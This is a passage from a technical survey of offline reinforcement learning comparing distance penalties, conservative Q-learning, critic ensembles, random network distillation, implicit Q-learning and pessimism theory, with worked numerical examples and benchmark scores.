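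ANQ's backup avoids a problem with multimodal data that its final policy still has. Mao and colleagues point out that methods such as TD3+BC and PRDC cannot guarantee that their actors stay inside the neighborhoods when logged actions form several modes. But ANQ extracts its final policy by weighted squared-error regression toward the shifted actions, which can also average the passes on either side of the box.

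Published results do not favor the more refined distances. These are summed D4RL scores for nine locomotion datasets (medium, medium-replay and medium-expert) and six AntMaze datasets, using each method's own paper except for TD3+BC, where they come from Ran and colleagues' comparison:

| Method | What it measures | Locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | Distance to the logged action, in the actor | 677 | 146 |
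| DOGE | Average distance to logged actions | 729 | 403 |
| PRDC | Distance to the nearest logged pair | 811 | 455 |
| ANQ | Distance from a logged action, in the backup | 808 | 442 |
| ReBRAC | Distance to the logged action, in actor and critic | 796 | 461 |

The protocols differ, so gaps of 10 or 20 points mean little. But ReBRAC matches PRDC and ANQ despite using the crudest distance, which suggests that network design and tuning matter at least as much on these benchmarks as the choice of distance.

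There is better evidence that ANQ works on poor data. Mao and colleagues mixed expert and random transitions in different proportions, and ANQ generally beat CQL, IQL and SPOT, with a larger lead when expert data were scarce. Radii that adapt to the advantage worked better than a fixed radius. When Mao and colleagues discarded different amounts of the AntMaze data, ANQ also beat IQL and SPOT at nearly every amount.

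### A distance penalty on the reward

Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, adds a distance penalty to IQL. The method, Geo-IQL, computes each logged pair's average distance $\tilde U$ to its 10 nearest neighbors, after rescaling the state but not the action. It then subtracts a penalty from the logged reward:

$$r_{\text{geo}} = r - \lambda\max(0,U), \qquad U = \frac{\tilde U-\tau}{\sigma}.$$

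The threshold $\tau$ is the 30th percentile of the distances, and $\sigma$ is the median deviation from it. The weight $\lambda$ also rises with $U$. Geo-IQL computes all penalties before training, so the training loop runs as fast as IQL's.

Wanjari justifies the penalty with a *Lipschitz* argument. A function is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if its value changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Suppose the learned $\hat Q$ and the true $Q^*$ have constants $\hat L$ and $L^*$, and differ by at most $\epsilon$ on logged pairs. At a distance $d$ from the nearest logged pair, the two can differ by at most

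$$\lvert\hat Q(s,a)-Q^*(s,a)\rvert \le (\hat L+L^*)\,d+\epsilon.$$

Subtracting $\lambda d$ therefore gives a lower bound on the true value if $\lambda$ is at least $\hat L+L^*+\epsilon/d_{\min}$, where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance at which the bound has to hold.

The constants can make this bound useless. If a change of 0.05 in velocity turns a pass worth 0.9 into a collision worth 0, $L^*$ is at least 18. An action only 0.1 from the data then loses at least 1.8, more than any action in the arm's task is worth.

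The argument also doesn't match the algorithm, because it concerns unlogged pairs and Geo-IQL penalizes only logged ones, whose distance to the dataset is zero. Geo-IQL measures how isolated each logged pair is, which amounts to estimating density. It penalizes about 70 percent of the log, including rare actions that worked well. Like other density scores, it will tend to penalize actions more in states where the logged actions are widely spread than in states where they are tightly clustered.

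Wanjari tested Geo-IQL on three medium-replay datasets with five seeds each. On Hopper, Geo-IQL scored 98.9 and IQL scored 80.1, with standard deviations of 5.3 and 21.8. Geo-IQL scored slightly higher than IQL on Walker2d (82.1 vs. 80.2) and slightly lower on HalfCheetah (42.5 vs. 43.7). The Hopper gain is partly due to a weak baseline, since Mao and colleagues list 94.7 for IQL on the same data.

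The second test used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, to choose among 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. Geo-IQL matched the clinicians' choices less often than IQL overall (64.2 percent versus 68.7 percent) but more often in the last steps of treatment (86.4 percent versus 75.0 percent). Its doses of blood-pressure drugs also deviated more from the clinicians' doses (0.572 versus 0.496 on the study's scale). Wanjari interprets this as safe improvement, citing a positive difference between the estimated values of the policy's actions and the clinicians'. But those estimates come from the agent's own critic, whose accuracy is in doubt. The last steps include those of patients who died, so matching the clinicians there does not necessarily mean good treatment. None of the measures estimates how many patients would survive.

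## Lowering the value of unlogged actions, or never querying it

These methods change the critic to keep the actor from favoring unlogged actions whose values are overestimated. Most need neither a behavior model nor a distance measure. During training, some lower the estimated values of actions suspected of being out-of-distribution, and one never computes those values.

### Conservative Q-learning

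Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add one term to the critic's usual loss. If $y$ is the backup target, the loss of conservative Q-learning (CQL) is

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

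The distribution $\mu$ favors actions to which the critic currently assigns high values. Minimizing the loss lowers the values of those actions and raises the values of logged actions, while the squared error keeps the values of logged actions near their targets. In the most common version, $\mu(a\mid s)$ is proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$.

Suppose the arm can only go left, right or straight when it reaches the bottle. Operators went left 70 percent of the time and right 30 percent, and the critic overestimates the value of going straight. The table shows one gradient step, with $\alpha$ times the learning rate equal to 0.5. The critic already fits its targets for left and right, so only the new term changes the values.

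| Action | Share of the log | Share under $\mu$ | Q-value before | Q-value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Right | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Straight on | 0 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

In later steps, the squared error pulls the value of left back toward 0.6 and the value of right toward 0.7. Going straight has no logged target, so nothing stops its value from falling.

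The new term moves each value in proportion to the difference between the action's share of the log and its share under $\mu$, here by half that difference. This replaces a detector, because it lowers the critic's value for any action that is more common under $\mu$ than in the operators' log. It needs no threshold, but it doesn't flag unlogged actions, so a low Q-value after training may mean that an action is bad or only that the log lacks it.

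### What the lower bound covers

CQL comes with a theorem about the value of a policy $\pi$. It applies when $\mu$ is $\pi$ itself and the critic stores a separate value for each state and action:

$$\hat V^{\pi}(s) \le V^{\pi}(s) - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\chi^2(s_t)\Big] + \text{sampling error}, \qquad \chi^2(s) = \sum_a \frac{\big(\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\big)^2}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}.$$

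Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* that $\chi^2$ is the Pearson divergence between the two policies. It is 0.43 for always going left and 2.33 for always going right. If every state resembled this one, the discounted sums at $\gamma = 0.99$ would be about 43 and 233, so CQL would underestimate the value of the policy that always goes right by about $233\alpha$.

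The bound holds for the policy's average value but not for each action. The step above, for example, raised the value of going left above its target. A version of CQL that only pushes values down bounds the value of every action, but its estimates are much lower. On medium Hopper data, Kumar and colleagues found that it underestimated the policy's value by 157, compared with 7 for standard CQL.

The theorem also requires the weight $\alpha$ to be large enough to outweigh the sampling error, which is worst in rarely visited states. As the policy approaches the logged action frequencies, the penalty shrinks to zero, so the required $\alpha$ grows without limit. The policy must also change slowly compared with the critic, so Kumar and colleagues gave the policy a smaller learning rate.

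Their derivation also assumes that every action has some logged probability in every logged state, so it does not cover unlogged actions such as going straight at the bottle. If the values were stored in a table, the value of such an action would fall forever and certainly end up below its true value. A neural network shares parameters between actions, so the drop can spread to good actions nearby, to an extent that depends on the network. Kumar and colleagues extend the bound to linear critics and some very wide networks, but leave a full analysis of deep networks to future work.

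CQL's estimates were below the true returns on all three Hopper datasets tested, while BEAR's were too high by 4 to 1,399. CQL improved returns most on mixed data. On the medium-expert Walker2d data, it scored 98.7, and none of the five methods it was compared with scored above 11.3.

### When the penalty is too large

Suppose operators choose two actions equally often, and the actions have fixed targets of 0.9 and 0.1. Minimizing the CQL loss then leaves a gap of 0.40 between the two values at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.07 at $\alpha = 10$. A large enough penalty makes the values of good and bad actions almost equal.

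When some actions are logged more often than others, a large penalty makes the values follow the frequencies. At the bottle, once the value of going straight is negligible, any $\alpha$ above about 0.1 gives left a higher value than right, although right has the higher target. As $\alpha$ grows, a policy that chooses actions in proportion to $\exp Q$ approaches the operators' frequencies of 70 percent left and 30 percent right. The best $\alpha$ depends on the scale of the rewards, and *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* shows that CQL's scores on Walker2d change sharply with $\alpha$.

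Zhang, Shao and colleagues tested CQL on million-transition mixtures of random and expert data for Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Its scores fell as the random share rose from 50 to 90 percent. They attribute the drop to how the penalty treats rare actions, although having fewer expert transitions would make learning harder for most methods. Part of their remedy is to raise the values of logged actions more strongly, which cancels the penalty in any state where $\chi^2$ is below a chosen tolerance.

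### Disagreement between critics

CQL lowers the value of an unlogged action even if the critic estimates it well. Another method trains several critics from different random starting weights and penalizes an action only when their estimates of its value differ. All the critics fit the logged actions, so their estimates should agree on those actions. For other actions, the spread of the estimates serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

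An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, took soft actor-critic, which normally uses the lower of two critics' estimates, and raised the number of critics to $N$. Their method, SAC-N, uses the minimum both in the backup and in the actor's objective. If the estimates are normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected minimum is

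$$m - k_N\,\sigma,$$

where $k_N$ is about 0.56 for two critics, 1.54 for ten, 2.25 for 50 and 3.04 for 500. Taking the minimum therefore amounts to subtracting a multiple of the spread, but the multiple grows slowly.

Suppose the estimates for a logged pass average 0.6 with a spread of 0.02, and those for an unlogged push average 0.9 with a spread of 0.15.

| Critics | Expected minimum, logged pass | Expected minimum, unlogged push |
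|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.589 | 0.815 |
| 10 | 0.569 | 0.669 |
| 50 | 0.555 | 0.563 |
| 500 | 0.539 | 0.444 |

The pass ranks above the push only once there are around 60 critics. An and colleagues needed 200 to 500 critics on the Hopper tasks. This fits with what Kumar and colleagues had measured earlier: the minimum of 20 critics still overestimated Hopper returns by at least 2,000.

Adding critics helps little if their errors are alike. Near a logged action $a$ where the critics agree, the variance of their estimates a small distance $k$ away in direction $w$ is approximately

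$$k^2\, w^{\top}\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\big)\,w.$$

If the critics have nearly the same slope in some direction, their estimates for unlogged actions in that direction will also be close. Suppose every critic's estimate is 0.6 at a logged velocity, and their slopes with respect to velocity average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. At a velocity 0.3 higher, the estimates average 1.2 with a standard deviation of only 0.03, and the minimum of 500 critics is still about 1.11.

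An and colleagues therefore added a loss that makes the critics' slopes point in different directions. The resulting method, EDAC, needed fewer than 50 critics on Hopper. Across 18 locomotion datasets, EDAC averaged 85.2, SAC-N 84.5 and CQL 73.7. EDAC also trained faster than CQL because a GPU can evaluate the critics in parallel. Diversity among the critics mattered more when data were scarce. On 5,000 transitions from human demonstrations of handling a pen, EDAC scored 52.1 and SAC-N 9.5.

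Both methods chose a wider range of actions than CQL did. An and colleagues intended this, since they want the agent to use an unlogged action when the critics can predict its value confidently. Low disagreement among the critics therefore doesn't mean that an action is in the log, as was also the case with the ensemble in DOSER's detection tests.

### Critics that share a target

In SAC-N and EDAC, every critic trains toward the same target, computed from the minimum of their estimates, so the critics agree on logged actions whether or not the target is right. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) shows that a shared target can even turn pessimism into optimism, in an analysis of very wide networks with a lower bound equal to the mean minus one standard deviation.

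The problem arises because a network may raise its estimate for one action when training lowers its target for another. Suppose a drop of 1 in the target of transition B raises the estimate for action A by 0.5. The critics' errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 at A and 0.5 at the action that sets B's target. With shared targets, the penalty of 0.5 lowers B's target by 0.495, after discounting at 0.99. That raises the estimate for A by about 0.25, which more than cancels A's own penalty of 0.1 and leaves the estimate about 0.15 higher than it would be with no pessimism.

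With independent targets, each critic backs up only its own estimates, and the algorithm subtracts the spread at the end. If the errors at the two actions are independent, the spread at A is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.2475^2}$, or about 0.27. The correction is always a penalty, because a standard deviation can't be negative.

To test whether the problem was limited to infinitely wide networks, Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 small random simulations with linear critics. In 221 of them, training was stable and shared targets gave at least one action a bonus. They then built MSG, which uses independent targets and trains the actor on the mean minus four or eight standard deviations. With 64 critics, MSG succeeded 73 and 71 percent of the time on the two large AntMaze datasets, compared with 40 and 48 percent for IQL. Versions with shared targets failed completely in the medium and large mazes, although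 their code differed by only two lines. However, MSG's reported scores use the best settings for each task.

The evidence from the locomotion tasks is less consistent. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that raising the number of critics from 4 to 64 worsened the performance of the shared minimum on 7 of 12 datasets, whereas An and colleagues had needed hundreds of critics on Hopper. The two teams' implementations also differ in other ways.

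Independent targets don't help if all the critics make the same mistake. In the jammed-arm example, if every critic overrates the push by 0.1, their spread is zero and each critic's value for the logged command still settles at 9.9. Ghasemipour and colleagues also found that ensembles can need a CQL-style penalty on narrow expert data. They attribute this to the data's lack of examples of worse actions. In AntMaze, too large a penalty gave worse results than no penalty, except with a single critic.

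Training separate networks takes a lot of compute. MSG with 64 critics trained at about a ninth of the speed of a single critic. Ensembles that share most of their weights need less compute, but they failed in AntMaze under most settings.

### The dispute over random network distillation

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) describes a novelty signal that takes less compute and needs only two networks. A fixed network with random weights turns each input into a list of numbers, and a second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers on the data seen so far. A large prediction error suggests an unfamiliar input. Online agents add this error to the reward to encourage exploration, and an offline agent can subtract it instead.

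Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, explain where to subtract it. Every reward in the log belongs to a logged action, for which the error $b$ should be close to zero, so a penalty there would have little effect. They therefore subtract it from the value of the next action, which may be unlogged:

$$y = r + \gamma\big(Q(s',a') - b(s',a')\big).$$

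"Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration" reports that random network distillation (RND) couldn't separate logged actions from others well enough, so it uses the reconstruction error of a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) instead. The paper suggests that RND, which was designed for images and discrete actions, doesn't extend easily to continuous control.

Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on medium Walker2d data in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* and got a different result. When they compared errors on logged actions, random actions and logged actions with added noise, RND separated them about as well as an ensemble of 25 trained critics. In the earlier team's public code, the predictor had two fewer layers than the fixed network, which could have prevented it from fitting even the logged actions. Nikulin and colleagues couldn't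 confirm this explanation because the earlier paper doesn't list its settings.

RND gave poor returns when used as a penalty. To find out why, researchers removed the critic and trained an actor only to minimize RND's prediction error, with a small reward for randomness. The actor should have learned to imitate the logged actions, since they have the lowest errors. But with the usual design, which joins state and action into one input, the actor's errors stayed high and its actions could even move away from the logged ones. RND could therefore recognize an unfamiliar action, but it didn't give the actor a usable direction back to a familiar one.

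Changing how the fixed network combines its inputs solved this. In feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), the network computes features $h$ from the action, and the state rescales and shifts them:

$$f(h,s) = \gamma(s)\odot h + \beta(s).$$

Here $\gamma(s)$ and $\beta(s)$ are lists of numbers computed from the state, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. With FiLM in the fixed network, the actor reduced the error and imitated the logged actions. The full method, SAC-RND, roughly matched EDAC on locomotion without using an ensemble of critics. Its average score on six Hopper and Walker2d datasets ranged from 67 to 100, depending on how the predictor combined state and action.

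The predictor's size is another difficulty. If it is too small, it makes errors on logged actions. If it is larger than the fixed network, Nikulin and colleagues found that it sometimes reproduces the outputs for unlogged actions too, and the signal disappears. In *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024) still consider RND's signal often too weak to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. They replace the single fixed network with several, which lets them estimate roughly how often an input has occurred. The 2023 result therefore showed that the signal can work for continuous actions, but not that it works reliably.

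### Implicit Q-learning

IQL, the method of Kostrikov and colleagues, needs no penalty because it evaluates only logged actions in training. To do this, it adds a network $V(s)$ that estimates the value of the better logged actions in a state. This network trains by *expectile regression*, which weights positive and negative errors differently:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\,\big|\tau-\mathbb{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2\Big], \qquad u = Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

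At $\tau = 0.5$, $V$ is the ordinary average of the logged actions' values. At $\tau = 0.9$, an action worth more than $V$ counts nine times as much as one worth less, which moves $V$ toward the best logged value.

If going left at the bottle is worth 0.6 and going right 0.8, and the operators again choose them 70 and 30 percent of the time, the average is 0.66. The estimate rises to 0.70 at $\tau = 0.7$, 0.76 at $\tau = 0.9$ and 0.795 at $\tau = 0.99$. The critic then trains toward $r + \gamma V(s')$ with an ordinary squared error. In the jammed-arm example, the only logged command leads back to the same state with no reward, so its value settles at 0 no matter how much the critic overestimates the push.

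IQL trains separate critic and value networks to distinguish good actions from lucky outcomes. Applying the expectile loss directly to the critic's targets would overestimate actions with random outcomes, because the loss gives more weight to high targets. IQL instead fits the critic with squared error, which averages over outcomes, and then uses the expectile loss to compare actions when fitting the value network.

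IQL then trains its final policy by advantage-weighted regression:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\exp\!\big(\eta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))\big)\,\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big],$$

where $\eta$ sets how strongly the weights depend on value.

This design does not deliberately search beyond the logged actions, and it can give too little weight to good actions that are rare. If operators had gone right only 1 percent of the time, $V$ at $\tau = 0.9$ would be 0.62, barely above the value of going left. A higher $\tau$ would help, but the estimate would then depend on fewer transitions, so an error in one of their values would affect it more.

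IQL also leaves the critic's values for unlogged actions uncorrected. This does no harm in training, but IDQL ranks sampled actions with this critic, so it can select an overrated one. Weighted imitation isn't a complete safeguard either, because it can average separate modes of the logged actions into an action that was never logged.

*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports similar totals for IQL (1,033) and CQL (1,010) on 15 locomotion datasets. IQL has a larger lead in AntMaze, 378 to 304.

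### Variants from 2026

The pessimistic auxiliary policy that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2026 changes which action enters the backup. The method starts from the actor's proposed action and moves it a short distance in the direction that most increases a lower bound on its value:

$$Q_{LB} = \tfrac12(Q_1+Q_2) - \tfrac12\,|Q_1-Q_2|.$$

This expression equals the lower of the two critics' estimates. The shifted action replaces the original in the backup and in the actor's objective, and the size of the shift shrinks to zero during training. The shift is meant to find actions on which the critics agree, but it also moves the action toward higher estimates, so it could lead to an action whose value both critics overestimate.

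More accurate value estimates didn't produce a better policy on the medium HalfCheetah dataset. Adding the auxiliary policy to TD3+BC reduced the gap between estimated and actual returns from 133 to 17, but the score fell from 48.3 to 46.4.

Conservative Peng's Q(λ), or CPQL, keeps CQL's penalty but changes the target. It follows the logged trajectory for several steps and blends the value estimates along the way, instead of adding one logged reward to an estimated value. A parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets the weight on the operators' actions. With full trajectories, the backup evaluates a mixture of the operators' policy, with weight $\lambda$, and the learned policy, with weight $1-\lambda$. Without the penalty, the logged command's value in the jammed-arm example would settle at $9.9(1-\lambda)$, or about 3 at $\lambda = 0.7$.

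Because the longer target already reduces overestimation, CPQL can use a smaller penalty, and its scores varied less with $\alpha$ than CQL's. On the same 15 locomotion datasets, CPQL scored 1,252 in total, 242 points more than CQL. But its values are biased toward the operators' own performance, and according to the CPQL paper, one-step targets can be better when the logged behavior is poor.

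## How support constraints relate to pessimism

A support constraint forbids actions that the logged data don't cover. Pessimism leaves every action available but lowers an action's estimated value more when there is less data about it. Both guard against overestimates, which do more damage than underestimates of the same size.

### Why one overestimate is enough

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, consider an algorithm that estimates the value of every policy and selects the highest estimate. Let $V(\pi)$ be a policy's true value and $\hat V(\pi)$ its estimate. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the selected one, the loss from the choice, or *regret*, satisfies

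$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi) \le \min_{\pi}\Big[\big(V(\pi^*)-V(\pi)\big)+\big(V(\pi)-\hat V(\pi)\big)\Big]+\max_{\pi}\big[\hat V(\pi)-V(\pi)\big].$$

The first term is small if at least one good policy isn't badly underestimated, but the second is small only if no policy is badly overestimated. Suppose a hundred policies are worth 0.8 and another hundred 0.1. Underestimating 99 of the good policies does no harm, because the remaining one still has the highest estimate. Overestimating a single bad policy by 0.8 raises its estimate to 0.9, so it is chosen over the good ones and 0.7 of value is lost.

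This can happen without any neural network. Buckman and colleagues give an example with one state and 1,000 actions, each of which gives a reward of 0 or 1. The first action gives 1 in 99 percent of trials, and the log contains 10,000 trials of it. The other 999 give 1 in 1 percent of trials, and the log contains one trial of each. About ten of these bad actions will therefore have an average of 1, and the chance that none will is about 1 in 23,000. An algorithm that picks the action with the highest average will almost certainly choose a bad one.

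The same thing happens when an algorithm chooses among policies, so the example of a log of 1,000 actions in one state is less contrived than it may look. A grid of 64 cells with four moves in each has about $3\times10^{38}$ deterministic policies, and no log can cover more than a tiny share of them well.

### Penalties for uncertainty and penalties for distance

Buckman and colleagues describe two families of pessimistic algorithms. The *uncertainty-aware* family needs a function $u(s,a)$ that, with high probability, is at least as large as the error of a single backup computed from the log. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a separate value for each state and action, a standard statistical bound gives a $u$ that shrinks with the square root of the number of logs. The algorithm subtracts $\alpha u$ at every step, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Let $U^\pi$ be the discounted sum of $u$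 along the path of policy $\pi$. The regret is then at most

$$\min_\pi\Big[V(\pi^*)-V(\pi)+(1+\alpha)\,U^\pi\Big]+(1-\alpha)\max_\pi U^\pi.$$

At $\alpha=0$, the bound is small only if the logged data is informative about every policy. At $\alpha=1$, the last term disappears, and one good policy with low uncertainty is enough to make the bound small. The penalty has to differ between policies to have this effect, because subtracting the same constant from every estimate doesn't change their ranking.

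The *proximal* family penalizes distance from the logged policy $\hat\pi_\beta$, measured by total variation (TV), the amount of probability that has moved:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(s,a)+\gamma\,V(s')\big]-\frac{\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\hat\pi_\beta)(s).$$

Buckman and colleagues derive this penalty from the first one. They begin by splitting a policy's uncertainty into that of the logged policy and a difference:

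$$U^\pi = U^{\hat\pi_\beta}+\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_a\big(\pi(a\mid s_t)-\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s_t)\big)\,W(s_t,a)\Big].$$

Here $W(s,a)$ is the total uncertainty from taking action $a$ and following the logged policy afterwards. No value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, so no backup can be wrong by more than that. Putting this ceiling in place of $u$ everywhere makes $W$ equal to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. The last step drops the actions that $\pi$ takes less often than the logged policy. The probabilities that remain add up to the total variation, so

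$$U^\pi \le U^{\hat\pi_\beta}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\hat\pi_\beta)(s_t)\Big].$$

The first term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect the choice, and the second is the proximal penalty.

Buckman and colleagues conclude that a proximal penalty is an uncertainty penalty with a trivial uncertainty function, and that a better function would always improve on it. But this result depends heavily on the last step of the derivation. A constant ceiling alone gives every policy the same uncertainty, so it doesn't change how policies rank. The derivation favors the logged policy only because it counts the full uncertainty of actions that gain probability and ignores the uncertainty of those that lose it.

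At $\gamma=0.99$, the resulting penalty for moving 1 percent of the probability in one state is $100\alpha$. The maximum possible return is 100, so moving that 1 percent can gain at most 1. Once $\alpha$ reaches 0.01, the algorithm therefore copies the log exactly. The guarantee that removes the maximum over policies requires $\alpha=1$.

### The experiments, and the limit of infinite data

Buckman and colleagues compared the two families with imitation and with a naive algorithm with no penalty. The first test used an 8-by-8 grid with random rewards, in which one move in five went in a random direction. They first varied the data-collecting policy from random to optimal, keeping the log at 2,000 transitions. They then varied the log from 1 to 200,000 transitions, using a policy that acted at random half the time. They averaged the results over 1,000 trials. The uncertainty-aware algorithm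 did best. The naive one did badly when the data came from a nearly deterministic policy, but approached the optimum as the log grew.

The proximal algorithm did somewhat better than imitation and followed the same pattern. It didn't approach the optimum even with the largest logs, because its penalty depends on the proportion of the time the operators chose an action, not on how much information the log contains about it. If they chose an action a million times out of a hundred million, it still counts as rare.

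The second test used four games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with 500,000 transitions each. It included only the proximal form of pessimism, because Buckman and colleagues knew of no valid uncertainty function for neural networks. The proximal agent imitated near-optimal data well and improved on more random data. But in Freeway it barely beat imitation, while the naive agent came close to optimal on moderately random data. In both tests, Buckman and colleagues folded the theory's constants into a weight they set by hand. In the grid test, the proximal penalty was 10,000 times weaker than the one in the theorem at $\alpha=1$, so the experiments support the general pattern more than the bounds.

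"The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization" predicted that uncertainty-aware methods would make the proximal family, in which it included CQL, obsolete. So far this hasn't happened. ReBRAC, from 2023, penalizes plain distance from the logged action, and CPQL, from 2026, keeps CQL's penalty. Ensembles and random network distillation estimate uncertainty in neural networks, but without the guarantee that the paper's theorem needs.

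### Three actions and three rules

The criticism of proximal methods applies to density constraints, and an example shows how far it carries over to support constraints. Suppose a single decision earns a reward between 0 and 1. Operators tried action A 1,000 times and action B 10 times. They never tried action C, but the critic extrapolates a value of 0.90 for it. A 95 percent lower bound for an average $\hat\mu$ over $n$ trials is

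$$\hat\mu-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

| Action | Logs | Estimate | Estimate if at least 5 logs | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| B | 10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| C | 0 | 0.90 | excluded | 0 |
| Choice | | C | B | A |

Plain maximization picks the action with no data. The count-based support constraint, which requires at least five logs per action, picks B. Maximizing the lower bound picks A. If B's average stayed the same as it gained logs, its lower bound would overtake A's at 32 logs and reach 0.56 at 100.

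Both safeguards subtract a penalty from the estimate. For the lower bound, the penalty shrinks gradually as logs accumulate. For the support constraint, it has two levels:

$$\text{penalty}(s,a)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } a \text{ is in the support,}\\ \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A support constraint is therefore a form of pessimism with an infinite penalty outside the support and no penalty inside it. OSC's step penalty is also zero inside the support, but it is a finite constant outside.

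Because a support constraint applies no penalty inside the support, it can favor an inferior action when many actions barely qualify. Suppose the log contains A, with its average of 0.50, and twenty other actions with an expected reward of only 0.4, each tried ten times with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. At least one of the twenty will probably have succeeded six or more times, so the support constraint picks an inferior action about 97 percent of the time. The lower bound picks one only if it succeeded at least nine times, which happens in about 3 percent of logs. But if B's expected reward really is 0.70, the lower bound loses 0.20 by choosing A.

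A method that Han and colleagues describe, called InAC, shows how an algorithm can keep the support and discard the frequencies. It imitates logged actions with weights proportional to

$$\frac{\exp\big(A(s,a)/\alpha\big)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)},$$

where $A(s,a)$ is the advantage and $\alpha$ now sets how strongly it counts. Dividing by the logged frequency cancels the operators' preferences. In the example, each log of B would count 100 times as much as a log of A with the same advantage. The policy is then free to favor B, but it relies on ten trials as heavily as on a thousand.

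Buckman and colleagues count BCQ and BEAR as proximal methods, and include hard constraints in that category, because they regard all of these regularizers as upper bounds on total variation. A true support constraint is not an upper bound on total variation. In the earlier ten-action example, a policy that always takes the best action has moved 90 percent of the probability, and a support constraint does not penalize this. Their proof therefore doesn't cover true support constraints, and with unlimited data a method that uses one reaches the optimum if the best actions are all in the support.

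If the best action is outside the support, the outcome depends on how the designer sets the threshold. B makes up about 1 percent of the log, so a 5 percent threshold excludes it even if the log grows a hundredfold and contains 1,000 trials of B, with a lower bound of 0.66. A threshold on the count admits B once it has enough trials. Support constraints that use a fixed probability can therefore fail even with unlimited data, but only for actions rarer than the threshold.

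### Covering states as well as actions

In a sequence of decisions, each choice also determines which states come next. Kumar and colleagues include this effect in their 2019 paper on BEAR. They restrict the backup to a set of policies $\Pi$ and measure the restriction in two ways.

The *suboptimality constant* $\kappa(\Pi)$, written $\kappa$ in SPOT's bound, is the largest change the restriction can make to a single backup of the true optimal values.

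The *concentrability coefficient* $C(\Pi)$ measures how far the allowed policies can stray from the logged states. Let $c(k)$ be a number such that, after any $k$ steps under policies from $\Pi$, the probability of being in a state is at most $c(k)$ times that state's share of the log. Then

$$C(\Pi)=(1-\gamma)^2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}k\,\gamma^{k-1}c(k).$$

The weights add up to 1, so this is an average of $c(k)$ over all horizons. It equals 1 if one policy produced the log and $\Pi$ contains only that policy. It can be infinite if an allowed policy reaches states that are not in the log.

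If $\delta(s,a)$ bounds the new error in each round of backups, the expected gap between the final policy's value and the optimum is at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,C(\Pi)\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,\delta(s,a)\Big]+\frac{\kappa(\Pi)}{1-\gamma}.$$

Allowing more policies raises the first term and lowers the second. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a grid in which the logged agent usually heads for the wrong corner but sometimes moves at random. Unrestricted backups spread large errors from rarely logged moves into the well-covered part of the grid. Evaluating only the logged policy keeps those errors out but gives poor values, since that policy misses the goal. A support constraint confines most of the error to the rarely logged region and still allows the route to the goal.

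For the policies that only take actions with a logged probability of at least $\epsilon$, Kumar and colleagues prove that

$$C(\Pi_\epsilon)\le C(\pi_\beta)\Big(1+\frac{\gamma\,(1-\epsilon)}{(1-\gamma)\,f(\epsilon)}\Big),$$

where $f(\epsilon)$ is the log's share of the rarest state that such policies can reach. If that share is 0.001, then at $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.05$ the factor in parentheses is about 94,000. The theorem shows which way the trade-off runs but gives no usable figure.

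The threshold also doesn't control $f(\epsilon)$. If operators choose each of ten consecutive actions with 10 percent probability, each action is above a 5 percent threshold, but they would complete the whole sequence only once in ten billion attempts. A policy that obeys the support constraint at every step can therefore reach a state for which the log contains almost no data.

### Valuing rarely logged pairs at zero

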